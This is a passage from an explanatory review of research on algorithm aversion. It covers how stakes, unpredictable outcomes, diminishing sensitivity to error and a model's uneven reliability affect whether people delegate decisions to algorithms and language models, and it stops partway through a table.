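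Each person considered one of four decisions: whether they would win a coffee shop gift card, get a bank loan, join a clinical trial of a promising treatment, or have to pay a traffic fine of several hundred dollars. They were randomly assigned a human or an algorithm to make the decision. They were then told how much each would cost, how fast and accurate each was, and whether each would use private data, and they could switch from one to the other.

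| What varied | What people chose |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% chose the more accurate option when the error rates were far apart; about half chose each when they were equal |
| Starting assignment | 62% chose the algorithm if they started with it, 42% if they started with a human |
| Price or benefit | 61% chose the algorithm when it offered a better deal, 43% when the two were equal |
| Stakes | 56% chose the algorithm for the gift card, 44% for the traffic fine |
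| Speed | 57% chose the algorithm when it was faster, 48% when the two were equally fast |

Stakes shifted the choice by about 12 points, slightly more than speed but less than price or the arbitrary starting assignment. Private data made no meaningful difference. The comparison is rough because the size of each effect depends on how far apart the researchers set the options. A gift card worth $10 to $20 and a fine of a few hundred dollars are both minor next to a medical decision, and a wider range of stakes might have moved people more.

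Stakes alone don't explain the result for the loan. 58% chose the algorithm, statistically the same as for the gift card, yet someone who badly needs a car may lose more from a refused loan than from a fine. Of the four decisions, only the fine involves punishment, and people may want a human for that reason even when the sum is modest. Brookings gives no separate figure for the clinical trial, the only decision where health is at stake.

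Accuracy could outweigh people's tendency to stay with the decision-maker they were first assigned. When people started with an error-prone human and could switch to an accurate algorithm, 72% switched. When they had no information about accuracy, 65% chose the human. Many people who reject a machine in a poll may therefore be assuming that it makes more mistakes than a human.

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, looked at decisions about pretrial release and bank loans, which have more serious consequences. In their conjoint experiment, about 9,000 Americans compared pairs of decision makers whose features all varied at random, so that the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Each profile stated whether the decision maker was a human or an algorithm, how many defendants committed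 crimes or how many borrowers defaulted, and how often the decision maker wrongly classed white people and people from minorities as risks.

On average, people preferred a human to an algorithm with the same record, but they held both to much the same standards. They also gave each measure of performance similar weight whether the decision was about jail or a loan. Fairness between white and minority applicants mattered a little in both cases. Putting someone's freedom at stake evidently didn't change the qualities people looked for in a decision maker. Since a loan is already a serious matter, the experiment can't show whether a trivial decision would change them.

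### Where stakes make no difference, or only some

*To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) varied the severity of the harm within a single story, as the business experiment did, and found that severity hardly mattered. The analysis covered 709 people from Britain, Ireland and the United States. They all read about John, who is short of money and applies for a job or a mortgage loan, but is rejected by mistake by a human or an algorithm. In the milder version, he has to spend less on food and leisure for a couple of months to keep his house. In the harsher one, he loses the house and has to stay with a friend.

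People found the same mistake less acceptable when an algorithm made it than when a human did, with average ratings of 2.59 and 2.81 on a five-point scale. They were also much more inclined to stop using the algorithm than to fire the person (3.38 against 2.44). The harsher outcome made the mistake less acceptable and people's feelings about it more negative for humans and algorithms alike. Severity affected the two differently on only one measure. People were less inclined to recommend training for the human when the outcome was harsh, while their wish to see the algorithm improved stayed the same.

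This conflicts with the business experiment less directly than it seems to. Renier and colleagues asked how people react after a mistake, while the students in Wolfsburg chose before anything had gone wrong. The two versions of John's story are also fairly similar in severity. In a pilot test, the average severity rating rose only from 3.26 to 3.79 for the job and from 3.45 to 3.96 for the loan. The researchers had piloted an even harsher version but didn't use it in the main experiment. In the business experiment, by contrast, the consequences ranged from almost nothing to the end of the company.

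In a third study, part of the effect appeared in only one of three situations. In *The Effects of Situational and Individual Factors on Algorithm Acceptance*, Utz, Wolfers and Göritz (2021) asked 1,127 German adults about decisions from the COVID-19 pandemic: which patients get a ventilator, which businesses get financial aid, and how long curfews should last for people at high risk. Participants were least willing to involve an algorithm in the ventilator decision.

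Some participants imagined making the decision and others imagined being affected by it, but their role made a significant difference to their answers only for the ventilators. *Algorithms Aid Decision-Making During Pandemic*, a 2021 press release from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, where Utz works, reports that people in the role of the physician were more willing to get a first assessment from an algorithm than people in the role of the patient. The patient's life is at stake in both roles, so the amount of harm can't explain the difference, but whether people imagine that life as their own seems to matter.

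The researchers chose the ventilator decision as the most morally charged of the three, and assumed that the other two were less morally charged because they were less severe. Severity and moral weight rise together, so the study can't show which of them made people reluctant to use a machine. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) find that people are less tolerant of a company using an algorithm when they feel that the decision involves a moral trade-off. This reaction could produce the same pattern even if severity had no effect of its own.

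### Why higher stakes might favour humans

Safety News' *Hey Siri, choose my medical expert* describes a University of South Australia study of nearly 2,000 people in 20 countries. People with more statistical knowledge trusted algorithms more than others did for trivial choices such as music, but less for serious ones such as health or employment. People with poor statistical literacy trusted algorithms about equally in both. Music and medicine differ in many ways besides stakes, as recipes and MRI scans do, but the finding makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to people misunderstanding the odds, because then those who are good with statistics should be the least affected by stakes.

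Another explanation is fear of blame. A manager who ignores the expert and follows a program into bankruptcy may expect harsher criticism than one who took an expert's advice and failed. This would explain why stakes matter, since there is little to blame anyone for when a failure does almost no harm. But it fits some of the evidence badly. In the Brookings experiment, people were choosing who would decide about themselves, so they had no reason to fear blame from others, yet they still leaned towards a human for the fine. In the ventilator case, those playing the physician could expect blame, yet they were more open to the algorithm than those playing the patient.

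Fear of blame can even make a machine more attractive. *Blame the Machine?* starts from the idea that managers may prefer an algorithm for unpleasant decisions, such as dismissing staff, because they can then blame it. Fear of blame could therefore lead people either to use a machine or to avoid one, depending on whether they expect others to accept it as an excuse.

People may also doubt that the stated accuracy applies to their own case. A success rate of 70% describes many cases, and a patient with an unusual illness may suspect that the machine learned from ordinary cases. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) cites earlier research in which people resisted medical AI because they felt it overlooked what was unique about them. Students in the first Wolfsburg experiment could see from the cards that the odds on their €4 were genuine, but such cards couldn't show a patient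 that a program would read their scan correctly.

There is good evidence that such beliefs matter. Bansak and Paulson found that the average preference for humans came largely from people who believed that humans perform better in the real world, whatever the profiles stated. A group of roughly equal size believed the opposite and tended to prefer algorithms. In the survey for *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, strong majorities in every country preferred human decision makers. A short account of the algorithm's data cut the majority by 11 percentage points, while a short account of the human's expertise added only 3 points. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) separates doubts about an algorithm's ability from plain dislike of it. People in that experiment rated answers to economic questions and didn't systematically favour those from humans. The ratings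 had few consequences, however, so dislike might still matter in more serious cases.

Other people may believe the accuracy figure but think it measures the wrong thing. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* calls this a task mismatch and illustrates it with an algorithm that predicts far better than judges which defendants will miss their trial. Someone could accept that and still want a judge to decide on bail, because they think the decision should depend on more than the risk that a defendant won't turn up.

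Doubt explains a general preference for humans better than it explains why that preference grows with the stakes. The students in the business experiment read the same success rates in both versions. They may have trusted the figures when little was at stake and become more suspicious of them when the company's survival was at risk. Researchers could test this by asking people in each version how often they expect the program to succeed. If their estimates stay the same and their choices still change, doubt can't be the reason for the change.

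The remaining explanation is that people want someone who can answer for the decision. In John's story, people held the human more accountable than the algorithm (3.85 against 3.23 on a five-point scale) and blamed the human more, even though they were more willing to get rid of the algorithm. Someone who has lost a house may want an explanation or an apology, and it makes little sense to demand either from an algorithm. If people feel that anyone who punishes them should have to justify it, this might be why they wanted a human to decide a traffic fine but not a loan.

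But the gap in accountability was practically the same whether John lost his house or only cut back on food and leisure. So if a wish for accountability makes people favour humans more as the stakes rise, accountability must matter more to them when the harm is greater. Renier and colleagues didn't measure how much it mattered. The business experiment didn't test the idea either, because in both versions the consultant could face questions after a failure and the program couldn't. To test it, researchers could keep the program and its success rate the same, and tell half of the participants that a named manager must answer for whatever the program decides.

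## How unpredictable outcomes change the choice

Whether to deliver a shock from an implanted defibrillator and whether to switch off a ventilator are both life-and-death decisions, but the right choice is much easier to predict for the defibrillator. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, in which people were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict.

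A forecast can be uncertain for two reasons, which *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with an estate agent. She usually prices rural homes and can give only a wide price range for a luxury home in the city. Part of that range is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from her inexperience and which she could reduce by studying more sales of similar homes. The rest is aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain for any agent with the same information because markets and buyers' tastes vary. A better machine can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but Dietvorst and Bharti were interested in aleatoric uncertainty, which limits every forecaster.

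### Rejecting the best possible forecaster

In one experiment described by Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers worked, participants chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's on forecasting tasks with different amounts of uncertainty. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. As uncertainty rose, its chance of a perfect forecast fell, as any forecaster's would, and participants became more likely to rely on themselves.

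They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, which makes this algorithm aversion in the strict sense. They gave more weight to their belief that their own predictions were more likely to be perfect.

Other experiments compared one forecasting model with another, so a dislike of machines can't explain their results. When two models did equally well on average, participants favoured the one that was more likely to be exactly or almost exactly right, even though it was also more likely to miss by a lot. They were also willing to pay more to upgrade to a model with better odds of a perfect forecast than to upgrade to others with the same average performance and expected earnings.

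In a Chicago Booth video, Dietvorst applies the idea to everyday tools. People happily use calculators, which are always right, and weather forecasts and driving-time estimates, which are usually close. Blackjack players can buy a card that lists the best move in every situation, but they still lose about as many hands as they win. Dietvorst says that people quickly abandon the card.

### Why a chance of being exactly right can outweigh a better average

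Dietvorst and Bharti's explanation is that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning each additional unit of error bothers them less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one off by 2 feels larger than the difference between one off by 10 and one off by 12.

A simple way to write this is to let the felt loss grow with the square root of the error:

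felt loss = √error

Suppose that in an unpredictable domain a machine always misses by 4, while a human is exactly right half the time and misses by 9 the other half. If felt loss is the square root of the error, the machine's felt loss is √4 = 2. The human's is 0 half the time and √9 = 3 the other half, which averages 1.5. People therefore prefer the human, even though the human's average error is larger, at 4.5 compared with 4.

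In a predictable domain, the machine might always miss by 0.25, while the human misses by 0 or 4 equally often. The felt losses are now 0.5 for the machine and 1 for the human, so people prefer the machine.

| Domain | Forecaster | Misses by | Average error | Average felt loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | Machine | Always 4 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Unpredictable | Human | 0 or 9, equally often | 4.5 | 1.5 | 40.5 |
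| Predictable | Machine | Always 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Predictable | Human | 0 or 4, equally often | 2 | 1 | 8 |

People may choose a human who is less accurate on average than a machine, as long as the human is sometimes perfect. Suppose the loss people feel is the square root of the error, and the human is right half the time and misses by 9 the other half. The human's average felt loss is then 1.5, the same as for a machine that always misses by 2.25, but the human's average error is 4.5. So if the machine always misses by the same amount, somewhere between 2.25 and 4.5, people choose the human even though the machine is more accurate on average.

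How much harm this preference does depends on how damage grows with error. If each unit of error does the same damage, choosing the human in the unpredictable case does only about an eighth more harm than choosing the machine (4.5 against 4). But some large errors are disastrous. A patient who easily tolerates a slightly wrong dose of medicine could be killed by a very wrong one. A common way to represent this is to square the error, which gives 16 for the machine and 40.5 for the human, or about two and a half times as much harm.

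The preference for a chance at perfection therefore does the most damage when stakes are high and harm rises steeply with the size of the mistake, but it is less clear whether people keep this preference in such cases. Most people avoid risk when their money is at stake, but diminishing sensitivity leads them to take risks with forecasting error. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, says that nobody yet knows how people combine these two tendencies. His experiments paid bonuses of about a dollar, so they can't show what people would do if a bad forecast could kill someone.

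### What people want from a forecast

That paper, published in *Management Science*, reports 16 studies of diminishing sensitivity, most of them about people's own predictions or their choices between models. In each of two studies, Dietvorst asked about 250 people how happy they, or someone else, would be with predictions that missed by different amounts. One study was about the number of spotted petals on a flower, and the other was about a bet on a die. The table gives the average ratings, on a nine-point scale where 0 is neutral, of participants who passed a comprehension check.

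| Prediction missed by | Happiness, flower | Drop from previous row | Happiness, die | Drop from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.21 | | 3.41 | |
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.52 | −1.96 | 5.37 |
| 2 | −0.36 | 1.05 | −2.15 | 0.19 |
| 3 | −1.03 | 0.67 | −2.29 | 0.14 |
| 4 | −1.60 | 0.57 | −2.46 | 0.17 |
| 5 | −2.11 | 0.51 | −2.60 | 0.14 |

The flower ratings are close to a square root curve. After a first drop of 2.52, an exact square root would give further drops of 1.04, 0.80, 0.68 and 0.59. The die ratings look quite different because almost all the unhappiness comes from missing at all, which makes sense for a bet where a near miss pays nothing. The square root therefore describes some tasks fairly well but isn't a general law, and Dietvorst doesn't commit to a formula.

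People show the same tendency when they make predictions themselves. Dietvorst told 250 people how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had, and asked them to predict the number for the next flower. The average was 3.2, the median 4 and the most common value 5. About 68% of people gave a prediction within half a petal of 5. When people in another study chose between three models, 61% chose the one that predicted 5, 26% the one that predicted 4 and 13% the one that predicted 3.2.

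A statistical model that minimises squared error would predict 3.2, which no flower can have. Designers often build models this way to avoid large errors, so some of the reluctance to use algorithms may arise because designers and users have different goals. Confusion about numbers doesn't seem to explain this difference, since people in two similar studies who did better on a short numeracy test were more likely to predict the most common value.

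One experiment tested whether this mismatch affects people's willingness to use a machine. Participants saw three numbers and predicted the output of a formula, which also included a random element that raised or lowered the answer by 1. After each of 20 practice rounds, they saw a model's prediction and the right answer. They then chose whether to base their bonus on their own next prediction or the model's. The bonus was $1 minus 10 cents for each unit of error.

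For half of the participants, the model ignored the random element and always missed by 1. For the rest, it guessed the random element, so it was exactly right half the time and missed by 2 the other half. On average, both versions missed by 1 and earned 90 cents. Yet 36% of people given the model that always missed by 1 used it, compared with 51% of those given the model that was sometimes exactly right.

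This is good evidence because only the pattern of errors differed between the groups, but the pattern explains only part of people's reluctance. In practice, participants missed by an average of 1.77, and just 2% beat the model. Even so, about half rejected a model that was more accurate than they were and exactly right every other time.

Another result is consistent with diminishing sensitivity but doesn't establish it. In that study, 87% of 502 people preferred a model that was exactly right in six of nine practice cases to one that was never exactly right. The bonus penalised squared error, so their choice cost them about 6 cents on average. But the model they chose had the smaller average error over the nine cases, 2.3 against 3.2, even though it missed by 3, 7 and 11 in the three it got wrong. Someone who cared equally about every unit of error would have made the same choice. The result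 shows only that people penalise large errors less heavily than the bonus did.

People will also give up a chance of perfection to avoid large errors. When one model always missed by 1 and another was perfect in two cases out of ten but missed by 4 or 8 in the rest, 92% of 504 people chose the model that always missed by 1. This is the expected choice if the felt loss is the square root of the error, since it then averages 1 for the steady model and about 1.9 for the other.

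Dietvorst suggests several reasons for diminishing sensitivity. People may find it harder to tell large errors apart, or may remember forecasts only as right, close or wrong. They may also want to do better than others, or have learned from contests and exams that only the best answers earn a reward. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

### When uncertainty makes people use the machine more

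Another experiment found the opposite effect on use. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had 609 people run an imaginary bread shop and decide each day how many loaves to order. Daily demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for some participants and between 50 and 950 for others. Most participants received recommendations from an AI tool for 30 rounds.

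People followed the tool in 48.3% of rounds when demand was highly unpredictable and in 37.5% when it was fairly predictable. But at the end, those who faced unpredictable demand rated their trust in the tool lower, at 3.82 out of 7 compared with 4.82 in the other group.

One reason for the difference may be how much help people needed. Following the tool in every round would have raised profits by only 3% when demand was predictable, but by 27% when it was unpredictable. Altintas and colleagues think that people facing unpredictable demand were more aware of their own limits. If so, unpredictability can make the machine look worse but also make people less sure of themselves.

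Under unpredictable demand, use of the tool started higher but fell by about 1 percentage point per round relative to the other group, closing the gap by the last few rounds. Altintas and colleagues suspect that people judged the tool by how well each order matched that day's demand, although its purpose was to maximise profit over time. That would fit Dietvorst and Bharti's account, because when demand varies that much, even a perfect ordering policy will usually look wrong the next day. But people may also lose faith in a machine after seeing it make mistakes, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

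Workers may also override a machine to appear skilled. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models this mathematically, assuming that highly skilled workers rely on their own information. The less accurate the algorithm is, the more often they disagree with it, so disagreement becomes a sign of skill. Less skilled workers then have a reason to override the algorithm too, even when it is more accurate than they are. The model predicts the same pattern as diminishing sensitivity. It may well apply to doctors or investment managers, but it is a poor explanation for the choices of anonymous online participants, who have no employer to impress.

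If people want a chance of perfection, they should also be more willing to use machines that learn. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people might think a learning algorithm is more likely to be nearly perfect than one that never changes, even if their past performance is identical. In five paid studies with 1,167 participants, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people did use algorithms more when a label described them as learning. But they may have expected better average performance rather than more perfect answers. The label could also mislead people about a truly random outcome, since learning from more examples can't make the next blackjack card predictable.

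Dietvorst and Bharti write that getting people to use algorithms for inherently uncertain decisions is "not a case of waiting until technology improves" (quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*). This is true if the uncertainty can't be reduced. But some outcomes look random only because nobody has measured the right things, and Holstein and colleagues point out that adding relevant variables may reduce even aleatoric uncertainty. A new blood test might make a patient's recovery easier to predict, and people might then accept a machine's forecast that they would have rejected before.

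### When it is reasonable to want an exact answer

Preferring a less accurate forecaster can be reasonable. Suppose a passenger has to catch the last train home. One route always gets her to the station 4 minutes late, while another is equally likely to get her there on time or 9 minutes late. The second route makes her later on average, but only that route gives her a chance of catching the train. Missing the train by 9 minutes is no worse for her than missing it by 4, so she shouldn't choose by average delay.

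The same is true of a contest where only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize. Dietvorst argues that designers should find out what users want before deciding how a model should trade small errors against large ones, and doesn't treat diminishing sensitivity as an error to correct. *Understanding When Laypeople Adopt Predictive Algorithms* (2025), which sets out a broader framework, explains that laypeople tend to judge an algorithm by how often it is nearly perfect, whereas experts usually look at its average performance.

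This defence works only if near misses are worthless and the human is exactly right more often than the machine. The second condition often fails. A blackjack player who ignores the strategy card and follows a hunch doesn't improve their odds. In Dietvorst and Bharti's experiments, people based their choices on how likely they thought each forecaster was to be perfect, and they could be wrong.

The defence based on diminishing sensitivity doesn't help with simple yes-or-no forecasts either. These have no near misses, so the forecaster with the highest success rate is also the most likely to be perfect. In the first Wolfsburg experiment, anyone who wanted the best chance of a perfect result should have chosen the algorithm, but nearly half of the students chose the experts for the serious services.

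Dietvorst also thinks that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm meets some target, when they should ask whether it beats the human. Chicago Booth describes a study in which participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. A student in Wolfsburg might similarly have thought the algorithm's 70% success rate was too low for an MRI scan, without holding the experts' 60% to the same standard.

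For *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about predictions of creditworthiness, reoffending, suitability for a job and healthy behaviour. Respondents expected algorithms to be wrong in about 20% to 30% of cases but would accept errors in only 5% to 7%. Many also thought these outcomes were more predictable than they are. For example, 61% overestimated the accuracy of COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict whether offenders will commit another crime.

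But Rebitschek and colleagues found no consistent difference in how many errors people would accept from human experts and from algorithms. High standards therefore favour humans only if people apply them to the machine when deciding whether to switch, but let the human carry on without meeting them.

People may also choose differently for one case than for many. Dietvorst studied single predictions, and he suggests that people might care more about average error when they set a policy. A patient gets one prognosis and may want the forecaster who seems most likely to get it exactly right. A hospital that uses a program for thousands of patients has more reason to look at its average performance and its worst mistakes.

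## How predictable the machine itself seems

To avoid a program's worst mistakes, a hospital needs some idea of which cases will cause them. Its staff can rarely see how the program works, so they have to judge it by the answers they have seen.

### Trust that grows from consistent behaviour

Researchers first studied this problem with industrial equipment. In the 1980s the psychologist Bonnie Muir took an account of how people come to trust each other and applied it to operators and their machines. In her account, trust begins with predictability, when an operator sees a machine behave the same way again and again. With more experience the operator comes to think of it as dependable, and may eventually have faith that it will work in new situations. Lee and See also treat a machine's track record as a basis for trust, along with an understanding of how it works and what its designers meant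 it to do.

A pump that ran today will probably run tomorrow. A language model's past behaviour is a poorer guide, because the model can get a question right and then get it wrong when someone rewords it. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that people misjudge such systems because they think of them as either conventional machines or human teammates.

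### When people see a machine make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested how seeing a machine's errors affects people's willingness to rely on it. In the first of their five studies, 361 people used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts for 15 students next to the true results. Others made their own forecasts and saw the results, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for forecasting 10 more students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

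People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model and the human make forecasts saw the model do better in the practice rounds, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. The same happened when people chose between the model and another participant, and in a task about airline passengers where the humans' errors were about twice as large as the model's.

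Participants reacted more strongly to the model's mistakes than to their own larger ones. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

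Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because people had expected far too much of it. In one airline study, the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 US states exactly right, and it got 6. They also expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people managed about 2, so the model was still the better forecaster and giving it up was a mistake.

People's wish for a perfect forecast, which Dietvorst emphasised in later work, can't fully explain this result. Every group in that study thought, on average, that the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Among the individuals who thought so, 63% bet on the model if they hadn't seen it perform, but only 55% if they had.

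Later experiments found limits to the effect. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants learned how large an AI's or a human's previous errors had been. Aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger, and people didn't abandon the AI when both had the same error. They abandoned the AI when its error was larger than they expected from a human, but not merely because it did worse than they had expected of it. Perhaps people respond sensibly to a summary of a machine's errors but react badly to watching them one by one, as Dietvorst's participants did. The experiments may also differ in other ways that explain the results.

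### From one answer to a guess about another

The business school model did one job, so its past errors were a fair guide to its future ones. A language model can do thousands of jobs, and nobody can try it on all of them first. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people who have seen a model answer one question judge whether it will get another right. They call this process the "human generalization function".

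On a fixed test, someone else has chosen the questions, and a model's performance is:

performance on a test = Σ p(x) × t(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the test that question x makes up, and t(x) is 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. In everyday use, people choose the questions:

performance in use = Σ h(x | model) × t(x)

The new term, h(x | model), is question x's share of the questions people choose to give the model. They choose questions they believe it will get right, so its performance depends on their beliefs as well as its abilities.

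A more capable model can therefore do worse. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model gets all arithmetic right and nothing else. Another also gets all multivariable calculus right, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Users of the arithmetic model soon find out what it can do and give it only arithmetic. Users of the calculus model see it solve advanced problems and assume it can do all mathematics. If they give it 100 questions of each of the three types, it answers 200 of the 300 correctly, or 67%, while the arithmetic model answers all 100 of its questions correctly.

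Whether these users are worse off depends on the stakes. They get 100 more right answers than they would from the arithmetic model, but also 100 wrong ones, so they are worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had responded to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of task.

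For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after a wrong answer than a right one. A program trained on these judgements predicted that, on average, people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For instance, it predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would rarely change people's beliefs about a model's ability in chemistry, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to change them.

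The researchers used this program to estimate what people would believe about eight language models, and compared the estimates with what the models got right. They also varied how costly a mistake was. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right one does good, and b is the believed chance of a right answer, relying on the model is worthwhile when:

b ≥ α ÷ (1 + α)

People should rely on the model when they think it has at least a 50% chance of being right if α is 1, and at least a 99% chance if α is 99. The table gives scores for four of the models. A higher score means that people's estimated beliefs matched the model's real abilities better.

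| Model | 50% required | 90% required | 95% required | 99% required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when mistakes carried a small penalty and worst when they carried the largest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

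The reversal is small, however. At the 99% level, the score measures almost entirely how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong, and does not account for GPT-4 giving fewer of them. The scores imply that people would give each of the eight models a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong. This is good evidence that people struggle to foresee where a capable model will fail, but weaker evidence that they would be safer with a less capable one. All eight models are also long out of date.

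### Why people guess wrong

One reason may be that people assume a machine finds the same things hard as they do. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people treat an AI's failure on a task humans find easy as strong evidence that the AI is bad overall. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, equally unhelpful answers reduced potential users' trust more when the answers were less like what a person would expect.

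People also seem to predict themselves better than they predict machines. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected simple tasks to take 99 seconds without AI, and the tasks took 94. With AI, they expected to need 43 seconds and took 86. The experiment measured speed, but people who misjudge how much time a machine will save may also misjudge its accuracy.

A newer experiment didn't find that surprising failures drive people away. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents.

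The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool, but they still lowered their bids only a little after the extra errors. Average bids were similar whether the tool failed on simple diagrams (23 cents) or complex ones (25 cents), and chance could explain the difference.

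Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of failures if they can see the pattern. People readily rely on a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, because they know its limits. In the team's experiment, both patterns were probably easy to spot. The team proposes testing errors that follow a hidden pattern or none at all, and expects people to mind those more.

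### How fast people learn, and what they hand over

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) followed 240 people as they learned about a simulated AI assistant over 30 rounds. The assistant was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each round, people answered themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

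The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In this setting, each new answer should change the estimate by:

change = (result − current estimate) ÷ (n + t)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n is how firmly the person held their original belief, expressed as a number of imaginary past cases. Suppose someone starts at 60%, as firmly as if they had seen nine cases, and the assistant's first answer is wrong. Their estimate should change by (0 − 0.6) ÷ 10, a fall of 6 points to 54%.

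People moved in the right direction, but only about half as far (52%) as their own predictions implied, so this person would stop at about 57%. The researchers worked out n from those predictions, asking participants in advance how a right or wrong answer would change their minds. Participants may have overstated how much one answer would sway them.

This caution can be consistent with the business school experiment, where people gave up on a model after seeing a few errors, because a modest change in belief can reverse a choice between two options that seem about equally good. People who hadn't seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human. Those who had seen it had about equal confidence in both, and most people with equal confidence chose the human.

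People's beliefs also carried over between tasks. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next, unrelated one. This misled people because the researchers had set each success rate separately. Some carryover may be sensible with real systems, since one that is good at grammar may well be good at planning trips. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expect an AI's abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't.

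What people delegated depended largely on these beliefs. A 10-point higher estimate of the assistant's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about a fifth, and 10 points more self-confidence lowered them by about a seventh, each with the other held constant. So if a machine's good grammar leads people to overrate its travel planning, they will probably let it plan more trips.

### Easy questions that the best models get wrong

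When people see a machine get a question right, they tend to assume it will also get a very similar one right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this assumption holds for 18 recent models. It used 136 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three close variants of each.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The top five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

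If errors struck at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 out of 16 only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models do better because they tend to fail repeatedly on the same version. But failing one version only weakly predicts failing the others. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question groups with any errors had them in just one version. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, but the models almost always got the other three right, so trying one of those three would not have warned a user.

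Knowing what people find easy doesn't help much in predicting what the models will get right. The models were right 89% of the time on questions that all four human testers had solved, and 93% of the time on those that one tester had missed. They almost always got logical deduction right, although people did worst at it, and they struggled with counting objects, which people found easy.

These figures overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were writing the exam. The human testers got 91% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models. They didn't answer the variants or repeat any questions, so the exam can't show whether people are more consistent than models.

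Even if people fail more often than machines, their failures may be easier to tolerate. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that the type of failure matters as well as the number, and that our intuitions about how an AI's behaviour carries over from one task to another are badly wrong. But the models' failures do follow some pattern. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading pictures, so a user who knew this could avoid many of them by giving the models only text.

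### Why a lower average can be easier to delegate to

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans to read and two programs to choose from. One reads 97% of scans correctly, and its errors could be on any scan. The other reads only 90% correctly, but all its errors are on the 100 scans of patients with metal implants. A radiologist, who reads 90% of any kind of scan correctly, has time to read 100 of them.

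| Program | Errors if it reads every scan | Errors if the radiologist reads 100 |
|---|---|---|
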